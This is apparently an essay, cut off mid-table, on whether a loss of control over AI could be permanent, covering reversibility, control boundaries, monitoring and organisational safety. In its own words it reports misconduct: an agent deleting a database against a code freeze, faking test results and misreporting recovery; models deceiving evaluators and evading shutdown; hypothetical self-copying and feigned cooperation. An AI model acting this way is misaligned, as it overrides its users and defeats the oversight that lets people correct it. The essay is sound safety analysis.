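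Some conditions also tend to weaken with time. A country that can't run its power grid without a particular AI system this year could train engineers and do without it in fifteen years. Similarly, if the craft of designing nuclear weapons died out, new designers could revive it, though they would have to redo much of their predecessors' work. Later generations could keep trying indefinitely, so even a small, steady chance of recovery each year would eventually be enough.

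Active opposition is different because it can respond to each new attempt. A system that learned from every failed rebellion might halve the chance of the next one succeeding. It would still have to keep working for centuries, which is demanding. Computers need electricity, replacement chips and repairs, and if people still supplied these, they could withhold them. Short of extinction, the clearest way to close all four routes is therefore a system that defeats every attempt to remove it and can maintain itself without people. Human rulers using AI could also oppose recovery, but they too would need people or machines to keep serving them.

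People who regained control of AI could lose it again if they built the same systems for the same commercial reasons. Bostrom describes a similar pattern, recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. He thinks it would need an unusual cause, one strong enough to destroy global civilisation, too weak to wipe out humanity, and likely to return each time people rebuild to a certain level. People would probably remember why they lost control of AI the first time, though, which makes an endless cycle less likely.

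### A point of no return with invented numbers

The operators' chance to regain control can end on a particular day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has started copying itself onto computers without permission. The number of copies doubles every 5 days, so it grows by about 14.9 per cent a day. Responders can find and remove 50 copies a day.

If the number of copies doubles every five days, N copies produce about 0.149 × N new ones in a day. Responders who remove 50 copies a day keep up when 0.149 × N = 50, which makes N about 336. Below 336, they remove copies faster than new ones appear, and the number falls to zero. Above 336, the number grows despite the removals. Starting from one copy, with no removals, the system reaches this threshold in about 42 days, because 2^(42/5) is about 338. If the responders removed copies continuously instead of once a day, the threshold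 would be about 361, and the system would still reach it in about 42 days.

A short delay decides the outcome. Responders who start when there are 300 copies clear them all in 17 days. Those who start two days later, when there are 400, face more than 1,000 copies after 17 days of work.

Two changes move the point of no return. Responders can start sooner, which means detecting the copies faster, or they can remove more each day:

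| Responders start on | Copies by then | Removing 50 a day | Removing 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 30** | 64 | Clear in 2 days | Clear in 1 day |
| **Day 40** | 256 | Clear in 11 days | Clear in 4 days |
| **Day 45** | 512 | Never clear | Clear in 11 days |
| **Day 50** | 1,024 | Never clear | Never clear |

Doubling the responders' capacity doubles the threshold to about 672 copies, but the copies need only 5 more days to reach it. Even a tenfold increase, to 500 removals a day, delays that point only from day 42 to about day 59. Detecting the copies 5 days earlier helps as much as doubling capacity. Slowing the copies' growth helps more than either. If they doubled every 10 days instead of every 5, the threshold would rise to about 697, and they would need 94 days to reach it.

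The "never" in the table depends on the example's assumption that the responders' capacity stays fixed. Suppose they start on day 50, when there are 1,024 copies, by removing 50 a day, and can also double their capacity every 5 days. They would clear the last copy in 24 days, by which time they would be removing more than 1,200 a day. Each copy also needs a computer to run on, so growth would stop once the copies had filled every machine they could use, and the responders could still be adding staff. Passing the threshold closes the operators' route only if they cannot increase their effort quickly enough, and even then the other three routes may remain.

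### What a claim of permanence has to explain

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but lose the capacity to build a viable future. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, though they may remain numerous and prosperous. The outcomes can overlap, and avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others.

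They insist that a claim of permanence requires evidence of more than severe harm. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, because the survivors would live in many places and could adapt. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove that a collapse is irreversible. Neither does a failure to recover by a certain date, which they think people should report only as a failure to recover by that date. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain why people will never again have a realistic way to get back what they lost.

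Their demand requires a separate explanation for the closure of each of the four routes. Operators' failure to stop a system is only weak evidence that their grandchildren could not stop it. Bostrom made a similar demand about collapse, since he expected people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a global nuclear war.

Failure to recover is still some evidence that a loss of control is permanent, but its strength depends on how likely recovery would be each year if the loss were not permanent. Suppose someone thinks a loss is equally likely to be permanent or to be one that people have a steady 1 per cent chance of ending each year. After 100 years without recovery, the probability that it is permanent rises from 50 to about 73 per cent, and after 1,000 years it is nearly 100 per cent. If the yearly chance is instead 0.01 per cent, 1,000 years without recovery raise the probability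 only to about 52 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula for the total risk. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation caused through AI, and E any of the three permanent outcomes:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, which could become permanent without any disaster first. The formula follows from the rules of probability and doesn't estimate anything, as they acknowledge. But it exposes a mistake people could easily make when they judge safety measures by how often disasters prove recoverable.

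A safeguard can make everyone safer even if it raises the share of catastrophes that are permanent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable one. Then 2 in every 12 catastrophes, or 17 per cent, are permanent. A new safeguard cuts these chances to 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively. The risk of permanent loss through catastrophe has fallen, but the permanent share has risen to 43 per cent because the safeguard mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes. That rise could be mistaken for a serious decline in people's ability to recover.

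Their demand is useful against arguments that jump from a frightening incident to the end of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues partly meet it by explaining why gradual disempowerment might not fail by itself and why a country that tried to rebuild without AI might fall behind. They say less about why no later generation would find a way to regain control, or how the machines would keep running for centuries.

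But Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how unlikely a route must be before it stops being realistic. Greaves's regime, which has a 1 per cent chance of falling, might count as an existential catastrophe under her test but not as permanent under theirs. The two tests suit different purposes. A historian who says a loss was permanent should be able to explain why nobody could have reversed it. People deciding whether to prevent a takeover have enough reason to act if they think it would probably last.

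### Why people may recognise it only afterwards

People may not notice when they pass a point of no return. Suppose the responders in the copying example start work on day 42, when there are about 338 copies, two more than the threshold. After ten days they have removed 500 copies and about 342 remain, which looks like a stalemate that a little more effort could break. After fifty days there are about 1,900. The responders would also need an accurate count to know whether they were above the threshold. If there were 400 copies and they had found only three quarters of them, they would think there were 300 and expect to win.

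The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how quickly the responders could add capacity, which they might learn only by trying. The same is true of the other routes. Nobody can know what every later generation will invent, so people can be more confident that a past attempt failed than that all future attempts will fail.

In other cases, the change is hard to see as it happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from an accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until a trigger point. Observers would probably blame the trigger, although earlier steps had already removed the means of responding. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted by Convergence Analysis, describes a world that "goes off the rails" without any single point at which most people recognise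 it. Ord makes a similar point about climate change. People's actions now could all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return.

The people in power may also hide the fact that the loss of control is permanent. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, which makes its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises a resistance and, given the evidence they have, reasonably continues to hope that it will succeed.

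If the resistance eventually learned that the dictatorship would almost certainly never fall, their estimate of humanity's prospects would collapse. A definition based only on how far the news lowers expected value would then count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. She offers two ways to get this result. One is to consider only what the event would cause, not what news of it would reveal about the past. The other is to use objective chances, like the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. The dictatorship's chance of falling was already almost zero before the discovery, whatever the resistance believed.

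Some losses might never be recognised. One of Ord's examples of an existential catastrophe is a world that forever fails to notice some serious injustice and so continues it. Lee's worry about human oversight suggests that people whose wishes AI systems had shaped could also fail to notice their loss, because they might feel that they were choosing freely.

People can also make the opposite mistake and believe they have passed a point of no return when they haven't. Chin and colleagues list giving up after the first failure as one of the ways people become unable to change their goals. If the responders on day 41 believed it was already too late and went home, the copies would pass the threshold the next day, even though fifteen days of work would have removed them all.

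## The argument that engineering discipline keeps change reversible

In the copying example, the responders who went home on day 41 gave up a contest they would have won. An optimist could generalize from this that people lose control of a technology through neglect, and that those who keep up good engineering practice can always go back. No one appears to have set out this argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction from the views of several writers, some of whom would reject parts of it.

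1. AI systems are artefacts that run on equipment, permissions and organisations that people manage.
2. People can make each dangerous step undoable, or withhold it from the system.
3. Faults appear while people can still correct them.
4. People maintain the discipline that all this requires.

If all four premises are true, people can stop an AI system that goes wrong and undo what it did. But the conclusion is about a whole technological transition, while the premise about dangerous steps covers only individual steps. A company can rehire any one accountant it has replaced with software, but if it replaces them all while young people stop training for the job, there may be nobody to hire. The premise therefore also has to cover combinations of steps, which is much harder to check.

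### A technology that people run

In their well-known 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. To prepare for catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan describes those preparations as unfinished but on track.

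In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains why he expects the change to be slow. Better AI models come first, then products that use them, then early adoption, and finally a reorganisation of work and institutions around the technology. Factory owners tried simply replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. It took them about 40 years to rearrange their factories around assembly lines, with power wherever workers needed it. He thinks the reorganisation around AI will also take decades and has hardly begun. Although AI companies can speed up the models, they can't reorganise everyone else's work.

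If Narayanan is right, people could make Collingridge's dilemma less severe, because they would see many of AI's harms before they had rebuilt their institutions around it. But the delay helps only if they act during it, since they would also come to depend on AI over those decades.

Research by Narayanan's team also suggests why companies might keep people in charge for now. An AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer questions, may succeed on 70 per cent of tasks. It could always succeed on the same 70 per cent, or it could fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. An agent of the second kind is of little use without supervision. The team measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they could tell that they had failed, and whether their failures were recoverable. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically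 but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently be any two of general-purpose, automated and suitable for high stakes, but not all three. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to supervise their agents, but it will weaken as reliability improves.

He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI systems that build their successors. He thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems did what their makers intended, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. He also warns that people who use agents as black boxes will gradually give up control.

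*AI as Normal Technology* rejects scenarios of sudden, very fast progress and presents itself as a worldview, without answering every counter-argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median gives little information about rare outcomes, so someone could accept their forecast and still see a one in ten chance that people lose control for good. One critic, in *ai is not normal technology*, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones, since AI's effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, although it doesn't show that the effects will speed up.

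Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that whether AI improves itself without people, under their close guidance or somewhere in between will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". The claim concerns systems he proposes, which would store knowledge in separate modules arranged in levels, like large software or a living body, so that experts could inspect and change the parts. He calls today's neural networks inherently uncontrollable, since they spread what they learn over billions of numbers that nobody can read or edit piece by piece.

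Erden also thinks today's networks can't drive a singularity, because they overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. If he is right about both, people could understand the systems that could improve themselves. But if opaque networks turn out to be able to improve themselves, his reassurance doesn't apply to them. Even if the systems were readable, experts would have to keep up with the changes the systems made to themselves.

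People manage the computers and permissions that AI runs on, but they can't inspect most of what runs there. Wesley Shu and Peng Wei (2026) add in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that a system's dependence on people doesn't give people control over it. Large bureaucracies and financial networks depend on human workers too, and they still produce results that no individual governs. In their view, control depends on whether people hold the highest authority in the system and can interrupt it. The premise that people manage AI's equipment is true today, but it establishes only that they have a way to influence AI.

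### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for finding out whether a system's controls would work. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, whereas older ways of analysing accidents look for the part that broke. Each level of the system places limits on the one below and needs information back from it. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

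Her hazard analysis method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can act on what and who learns what. Next they list the ways each control action could be unsafe, and finally ask how each unsafe action could come about.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers, and a supervisor who can stop it. The loss to prevent is money the company can't recover. The supervisor's stop switch could contribute to it, or cause a different loss, in four ways:

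- The supervisor doesn't stop the agent while it is paying a fraudster.
- The supervisor stops it when nothing is wrong, and honest suppliers go unpaid.
- The supervisor stops it too late, after the money has gone.
- The supervisor restarts it too soon, before anyone has fixed the fault.

Now suppose the agent makes one payment a second and the supervisor's log updates once an hour. The supervisor could be 3,600 payments behind even though the agent, the log and the switch all work as specified, so replacing a part wouldn't help. Having found this problem through the analysis, the company could have the bank hold each payment for two hours, giving the supervisor time to see and cancel payments that would otherwise be irreversible.

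*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this method to AI and notes that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than its human controllers. The paper also suggests that people might be able to direct a very capable AI system much as a chief executive, through layers of management, directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. Analysts have used the method on organisations of this kind.

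The comparison is limited because an organisation's staff want their wages, fear the law and sometimes report one another, and AI might do none of these things. The paper also mentions differences in speed and in the scale on which an AI system could deceive. It covers a simple case, in which humans control a process that contains an AI, and leaves out systems with several agents and systems that modify their own training. It is not yet known whether the method would work for AI far beyond human ability. If no effective control structure is possible for a planned system, the analysis could still help its designers see that they should not build it.

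A 2026 online essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that AI is unusual in her scheme because, unlike a chemical plant, it could in principle affect any level of the structure meant to control it, whether on someone's instructions or because its goals are wrong. An AI system could influence voters, lobby to weaken a regulator, or replace so many of a company's researchers that few people remain to object or report wrongdoing. Each of these would make the next harder to prevent. The essay's writer, who modelled such risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, sees loss of control as a process in which a series of such events precedes any point of no return. Well-designed AI tools could also strengthen the structure, for example by helping investigators trace which system did what.

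Leveson also worried about delay. Official standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind the technology. She thought it much better for company managers to take responsibility themselves. They can use her method to find where their control is weak, but it doesn't ensure that they act on what they find, and no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

### Undoing what an agent has done

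The argument also needs people to know which steps they can undo. Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to tools such as databases and web browsers. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting an agent's possible actions into five classes before the agent takes them:

| Class | What recovery would take | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
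|---|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading a database | Act alone |
| **R1: restorable** | Putting back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| **R2: compensable** | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
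| **R3: hard to recover** | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| **R4: irreversible** | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Sending private data to outsiders | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message that people have already read doesn't meet the last requirement, even if the backup is complete. To put an action in class R1 is to claim that R(S, A, C, T) is close to 1 when A is the agent itself. In class R3, R may still be high, but only if A is somebody else. The software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, and the class of a known action can depend on its details.

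Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi tested some of these claims of recovery. In one experiment an agent edited a file, and in some versions somebody else then edited it. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased the other person's work. A more careful method compared the versions to remove only the agent's change. It kept the later work if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

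Similarly, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state but also destroyed a row that somebody had added in the meantime. Anyone who checked only whether the database matched the original would have called this a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, the documented way to undo a saved change worked in the ordinary case. But when the change completed a merge of two versions, undoing it did not restore the record that a merge was under way. And when a colleague had since saved another change, the same method removed the colleague's change from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

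Recovery could depend on details the agent might not know. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of 536 tools gives a rough idea of how much of what agents can do is irreversible. About 62 per cent of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, 115 are classed as irreversible. These draft labels were made with AI assistance and are shaky. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 ratings he approved matched the catalogue. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo and six as easier. The experiments are stronger evidence than the labels, but Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, and they didn't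 test two people or programs writing at the same moment.

They also checked how often their rules would make an agent stop for approval, using 2,158 runs that other researchers had recorded with one AI model. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The harmful action could be identified in 29 of the hijacked runs. The rules would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule requiring approval for every action that changed something would have paused 18. The other 11 were caught because the rules treated visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out. But in 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. Of 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

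People can make many of an agent's steps reversible if someone prepares a way to undo each one and protects the work others do afterwards. This means frequent interruptions, and a person who approves requests all day may stop reading them.

### Withholding what nobody can undo

Some steps will remain irreversible however well people prepare, so the argument needs a way to keep AI systems from taking them. Shu and Wei propose three boundaries:

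1. **Irreversible decisions.** No AI system has final authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing self-spreading code.
2. **Critical resources.** No AI system directly controls weapons, energy systems, large computing clusters, capital accounts or privileged passwords.
3. **Self-expansion.** An AI system's authority to increase its own permissions, abilities or copies grows no faster than a small fixed rate, unless somebody outside approves.

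They claim that these boundaries keep people in charge even if nobody can prove that the AI always behaves correctly. The claim is attractive because such a proof is out of reach for systems that work in open-ended settings. They present it as a theorem about a measure they call control mass. The control mass of a person, institution or system is the product of four quantities: how many decisions it makes in a given time, how much each matters, how widely each takes effect, and what share take effect without outside review that could actually reverse them. By this measure, whoever has the largest control mass is in charge.

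Suppose a company's board makes 20 decisions a day, each final and with an impact of 100. Its control mass is 20 × 100 × 1 × 1 = 2,000. The company's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and 5 per cent take effect without review. Its control mass is 10,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 500, so the board is in charge.

According to the theorem, the three boundaries put an upper limit on the AI's control mass, and this limit is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution. The proof has gaps at both steps.

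A limit on the rate of self-expansion leaves the total unlimited. If a system's authority to expand starts at 1 and may grow by up to 0.01 a day, it can double in 100 days and reach 37.5 in ten years. Shu and Wei would also need to cap the total or set the rate to zero. Their third boundary also allows any amount of growth that outsiders approve. In the example, the managers could buy more computers until the AI made 100,000 decisions a day. Its control mass would then be 5,000, more than the board's, although it had made no irreversible decision, controlled no critical resource and expanded nothing by itself.

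A limit on the AI's control mass also does not show that it stays below the human control mass. A system capped at 5,000 could still have more control than a board with 2,000, and the board's figure might fall as it delegated more. Shu and Wei say that people keep residual control because they must authorise irreversible actions and release critical resources. That is a good reason to think people would remain in charge of those matters, but the boundaries already reserve them for people. For everything else, the theorem assumes that people keep more control than the AI, which is what it was meant to prove.

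The boundaries may still be good advice without a formal proof, but they would be hard to apply. Somebody has to decide which decisions count as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's labels show how much two assessments can differ even for simple software tools. Steps that are harmless individually can also cross a boundary together, as with the company that lost its accountants.

Shu and Wei describe how this might happen without anyone choosing it. An organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then access to more tools, then the handling of exceptions. Each step saves money that managers can measure, but the loss of control is spread across the steps, so no single one seems to cause it. As staff leave and other software comes to depend on the AI's output, reversing the early steps gets more expensive, as in Arthur's model of adoption. Their account is theoretical, with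 no measurements from real organisations, and it conflicts with Narayanan's expectation of slow change. They argue that AI is so cheap to copy and build into existing work that the delays that once slowed dangerous technologies are disappearing.

### Many small risks

Even if people withhold most of the dangerous steps, a few will slip through. Shu and Wei give a formula for how such chances add up. If an AI system takes N actions, and each has a chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is:

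P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p, the chance that a single action causes a loss, is one in a million, which would be an excellent record for a human worker. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of a loss is about 9.5 per cent. Over a million actions it is 1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, and over ten million a loss is nearly certain. To keep the risk at 1 per cent over a million actions, p would have to be about one in 100 million. A company's agents could therefore be likely to cause a loss even if the company is right that each action is very safe.

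The formula assumes that, given the state of the system, the actions are independent, so knowing that one failed doesn't change the probability that another will. This assumption can easily be false when agents share the same software. At one extreme, the software could have a one in a million chance of containing a flaw that makes every action fail. The chance of any loss over a million actions would then be one in a million, not 63 per cent, but if a loss occurred, all million actions would fail. At the other extreme, if at most one of the million actions could fail, the chance of a loss would be 100 per cent. Without independence, a one in a million chance of failure per action implies only that P lies between those two figures.

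Uncertainty about p has a smaller effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of a loss over a million actions falls from 63 per cent to ½ × (1 − e⁻²), or about 43 per cent. The 63 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning about scale, but it shouldn't be quoted as a forecast.

Correcting faults makes a bigger difference. Suppose engineers learn from near misses and halve p after every 100,000 actions. The expected number of losses is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of a loss stays below about 18 per cent however long the system runs. Shu and Wei instead assume that p never falls below some fixed level above zero, which makes a loss certain eventually. The argument from engineering discipline holds only if p keeps falling faster than the number of actions grows, which requires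 engineers to find faults through near misses before those faults cause irreversible losses.

### Errors that feedback cannot correct

A monitor can correct an AI trading agent that drifts above its spending limit by detecting and selling the excess, using the same kind of feedback as a thermostat. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study what happens when an error is a sudden jump that nobody can reverse. The paper is preliminary and gives only the views of Sriram Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Seung Jung Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board.

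One paper models the monitoring of a group of financial agents as a control problem in which the monitors see only part of what happens. In this model, errors that build up gradually can be manageable if the monitors see them and respond soon enough. The chance that an irreversible event eventually takes the system out of its safe state depends only on how often such events arise, so no policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run can change it.

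Suppose, with invented figures, that irreversible events arise at a rate of 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one over 30 years is then 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 per cent. Doubling the number of monitors leaves that chance unchanged. If designers cut the rate to 0.1 per cent a year, for instance by removing the agents' ability to send certain transfers, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

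The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing the monitors do affects when the irreversible event happens. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that monitoring makes no difference. A leak of customers' records within a second fits the assumption well, since an alarm would ring only after the data had gone. The flash crash doesn't fit, because the exchanges' rules and records let them reverse most of the damage by cancelling trades. An action that must wait for a person's approval doesn't fit either, if the person has time to examine it and reason to refuse. Because that approval comes before the event, it is closer to prevention than to monitoring.

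For the reversibility argument, this means that closer monitoring can't make up for missing prevention. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reducing the financial system's dependence on any single underlying AI model, because a flaw in a model shared by a thousand banks could hit all of them at once, and adding more banks with the same model would not dilute the risk. They also argue that a dangerous ability stays deleted however clever an attacker becomes, whereas detection has to improve every time the attacker does. Their figures are illustrative, and they name calibrating their model with real data as the main open problem.

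### Whether faults appear in time

Testing and monitoring can find only the faults that show in behaviour. A capable AI system might behave well while people could still correct it, and misbehave only afterwards. This is a serious problem for the argument, because these are the systems people would most want to correct.

People could lose control of an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which can work out that people would change or stop it if they found out. While people can still do that, cooperating serves the system's goals better than resisting. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes such a scenario, in which the system accepts people's commands only when they support its own goals or don't interfere with them. Its supervisors would see a helpful system and might reward its good record with more authority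 until they could no longer take it back.

A calculation shows why a good record would be weak evidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a system has a fault, and the system then passes 1,000 tests. If the fault is an ordinary one that would cause an error in 1 test in 100, the chance that the system has it drops to about two in a million. If the fault never shows during tests, a faulty system would pass as often as a sound one, so the chance remains 5 per cent.

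Perfect concealment is an extreme assumption, though. If the faulty system slipped up once in 10,000 tests, 1,000 clean tests would lower the 5 per cent only to about 4.5, but 50,000 would bring it below 0.04. Current systems do seem to slip. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), researchers have seen models deceive evaluators and change code to avoid being shut down. The *Q&A* describes loss of control as incremental. A model might withhold information, then mislead people, and eventually act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. If loss of control usually follows that order, people would get warnings.

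The Institute adds that some of these behaviours have appeared in products, where people often dismissed them as glitches. Warnings from weaker systems help only if people act on them and if stronger systems fail in similar ways. Faults in weaker systems might be visible because those systems are bad at concealment, and engineers who removed every visible fault could be left with the hidden ones.

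Erden argues that if AI stored its knowledge in readable modules, experts could look inside it for its goals instead of inferring them from its conduct. That would deal with the problem directly, but this approach isn't available for the networks now in use.

Another reply is that people don't need to know whether a system is trustworthy if it lacks the power to do irreversible harm. A bank doesn't give every cashier the keys to the vault, however honest they all seem. Shu and Wei's boundaries work this way, denying AI final authority over irreversible decisions whatever its record. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, attributes a similar view to Narayanan and Kapoor, that control is enough to reduce the risk without alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend). The group disputes this view, as well as Narayanan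 and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

The cashier comparison supports both sides. Limits on a cashier hold because the managers who set them are at least as capable as the cashier and can do the bank's work without that person. With AI, people would have to keep limits on a system that might understand their organisation better than they did, even as its usefulness and clean record gave them reasons to relax those limits. The limits could still hold, because an AI system doesn't gain authority over weapons or passwords just by being clever. But it might gain that authority by being persuasive, or because a manager wanted the work done sooner.

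This reply also changes what the argument depends on. People who can't be sure that faults will appear in time can still be safe if they never let the system take an irreversible step, however well it behaves. They then give up whatever the system could have earned with more authority, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of loss to gradually weaken such rules.

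## Whether the discipline holds in practice

Rules against irreversible steps work only if people follow them. The argument's last premise, that people maintain the discipline it requires, is a claim about organisations, and sociologists debated a version of it long before AI companies existed.

### Accidents in hazardous industries

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so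 its engineers know what could fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected small failures there to combine in ways nobody had imagined. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve in the cooling system stuck open and let water escape. A control room light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

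Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem, because complex interactions require operators who can improvise on the spot, which conflicts with the strict central rules that tight coupling requires. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. Jets land on a carrier's short deck in quick succession, close to fuel and bombs, yet serious accidents are rare. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported that the ship normally runs by rank, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop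 a landing. This partly answers Perrow, since it shows that one organisation can switch between central rules and local judgement. The group also stressed constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety ahead of output.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied American nuclear weapons during the Cold War because the armed forces had money, discipline and a very strong reason to avoid mistakes. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove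 onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

Sagan also found that backups could create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. It was on patrol to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders would not mistake a broken radio link for a Soviet attack. If the plane had hit the radar station, the crash could have looked like an attack. Military commands also had reasons to play down near misses, so they learned less from them than they might have. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

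La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organisation prevents every accident. They had described how a few organisations come close, at great expense and with technology they know well. His objection is reasonable, but it makes aircraft carriers a poor guide to AI, because their crews have decades of experience with planes that change slowly, while AI developers replace their most capable models every few months.

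Perrow's theory is about whether accidents happen, not whether people can recover from them. The accident at Three Mile Island permanently disabled one reactor, but the plant's other reactor later returned to service and ran until 2019. An optimist about reversibility can therefore accept that AI will have normal accidents and still expect people to recover from them.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his project's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, report that the agent ignored this and other instructions, including one repeated eleven times in capital letters. It also created 4,000 fictional users and false test results. Stix and colleagues classed the deletion as a deviation, too small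 to count as loss of control.

Lemkin found the deletion within about a day. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An ordinary backup had undone damage that repeated instructions had failed to prevent, which is good evidence for the argument from engineering discipline. But if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data even though the backup was intact. An agent's account of its own actions can therefore make people less likely to try to reverse them, even when they would succeed.

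Navneet and Chandra blame the people around the agent as well. An experimental tool had direct access to the live system, had more permissions than it needed, and could take destructive steps without anyone's approval. Replit afterwards announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. This separation was already standard practice, so the discipline existed before the accident but Replit had not applied it.

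### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next case was much larger. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026 it fell victim to agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give the sequence:

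| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
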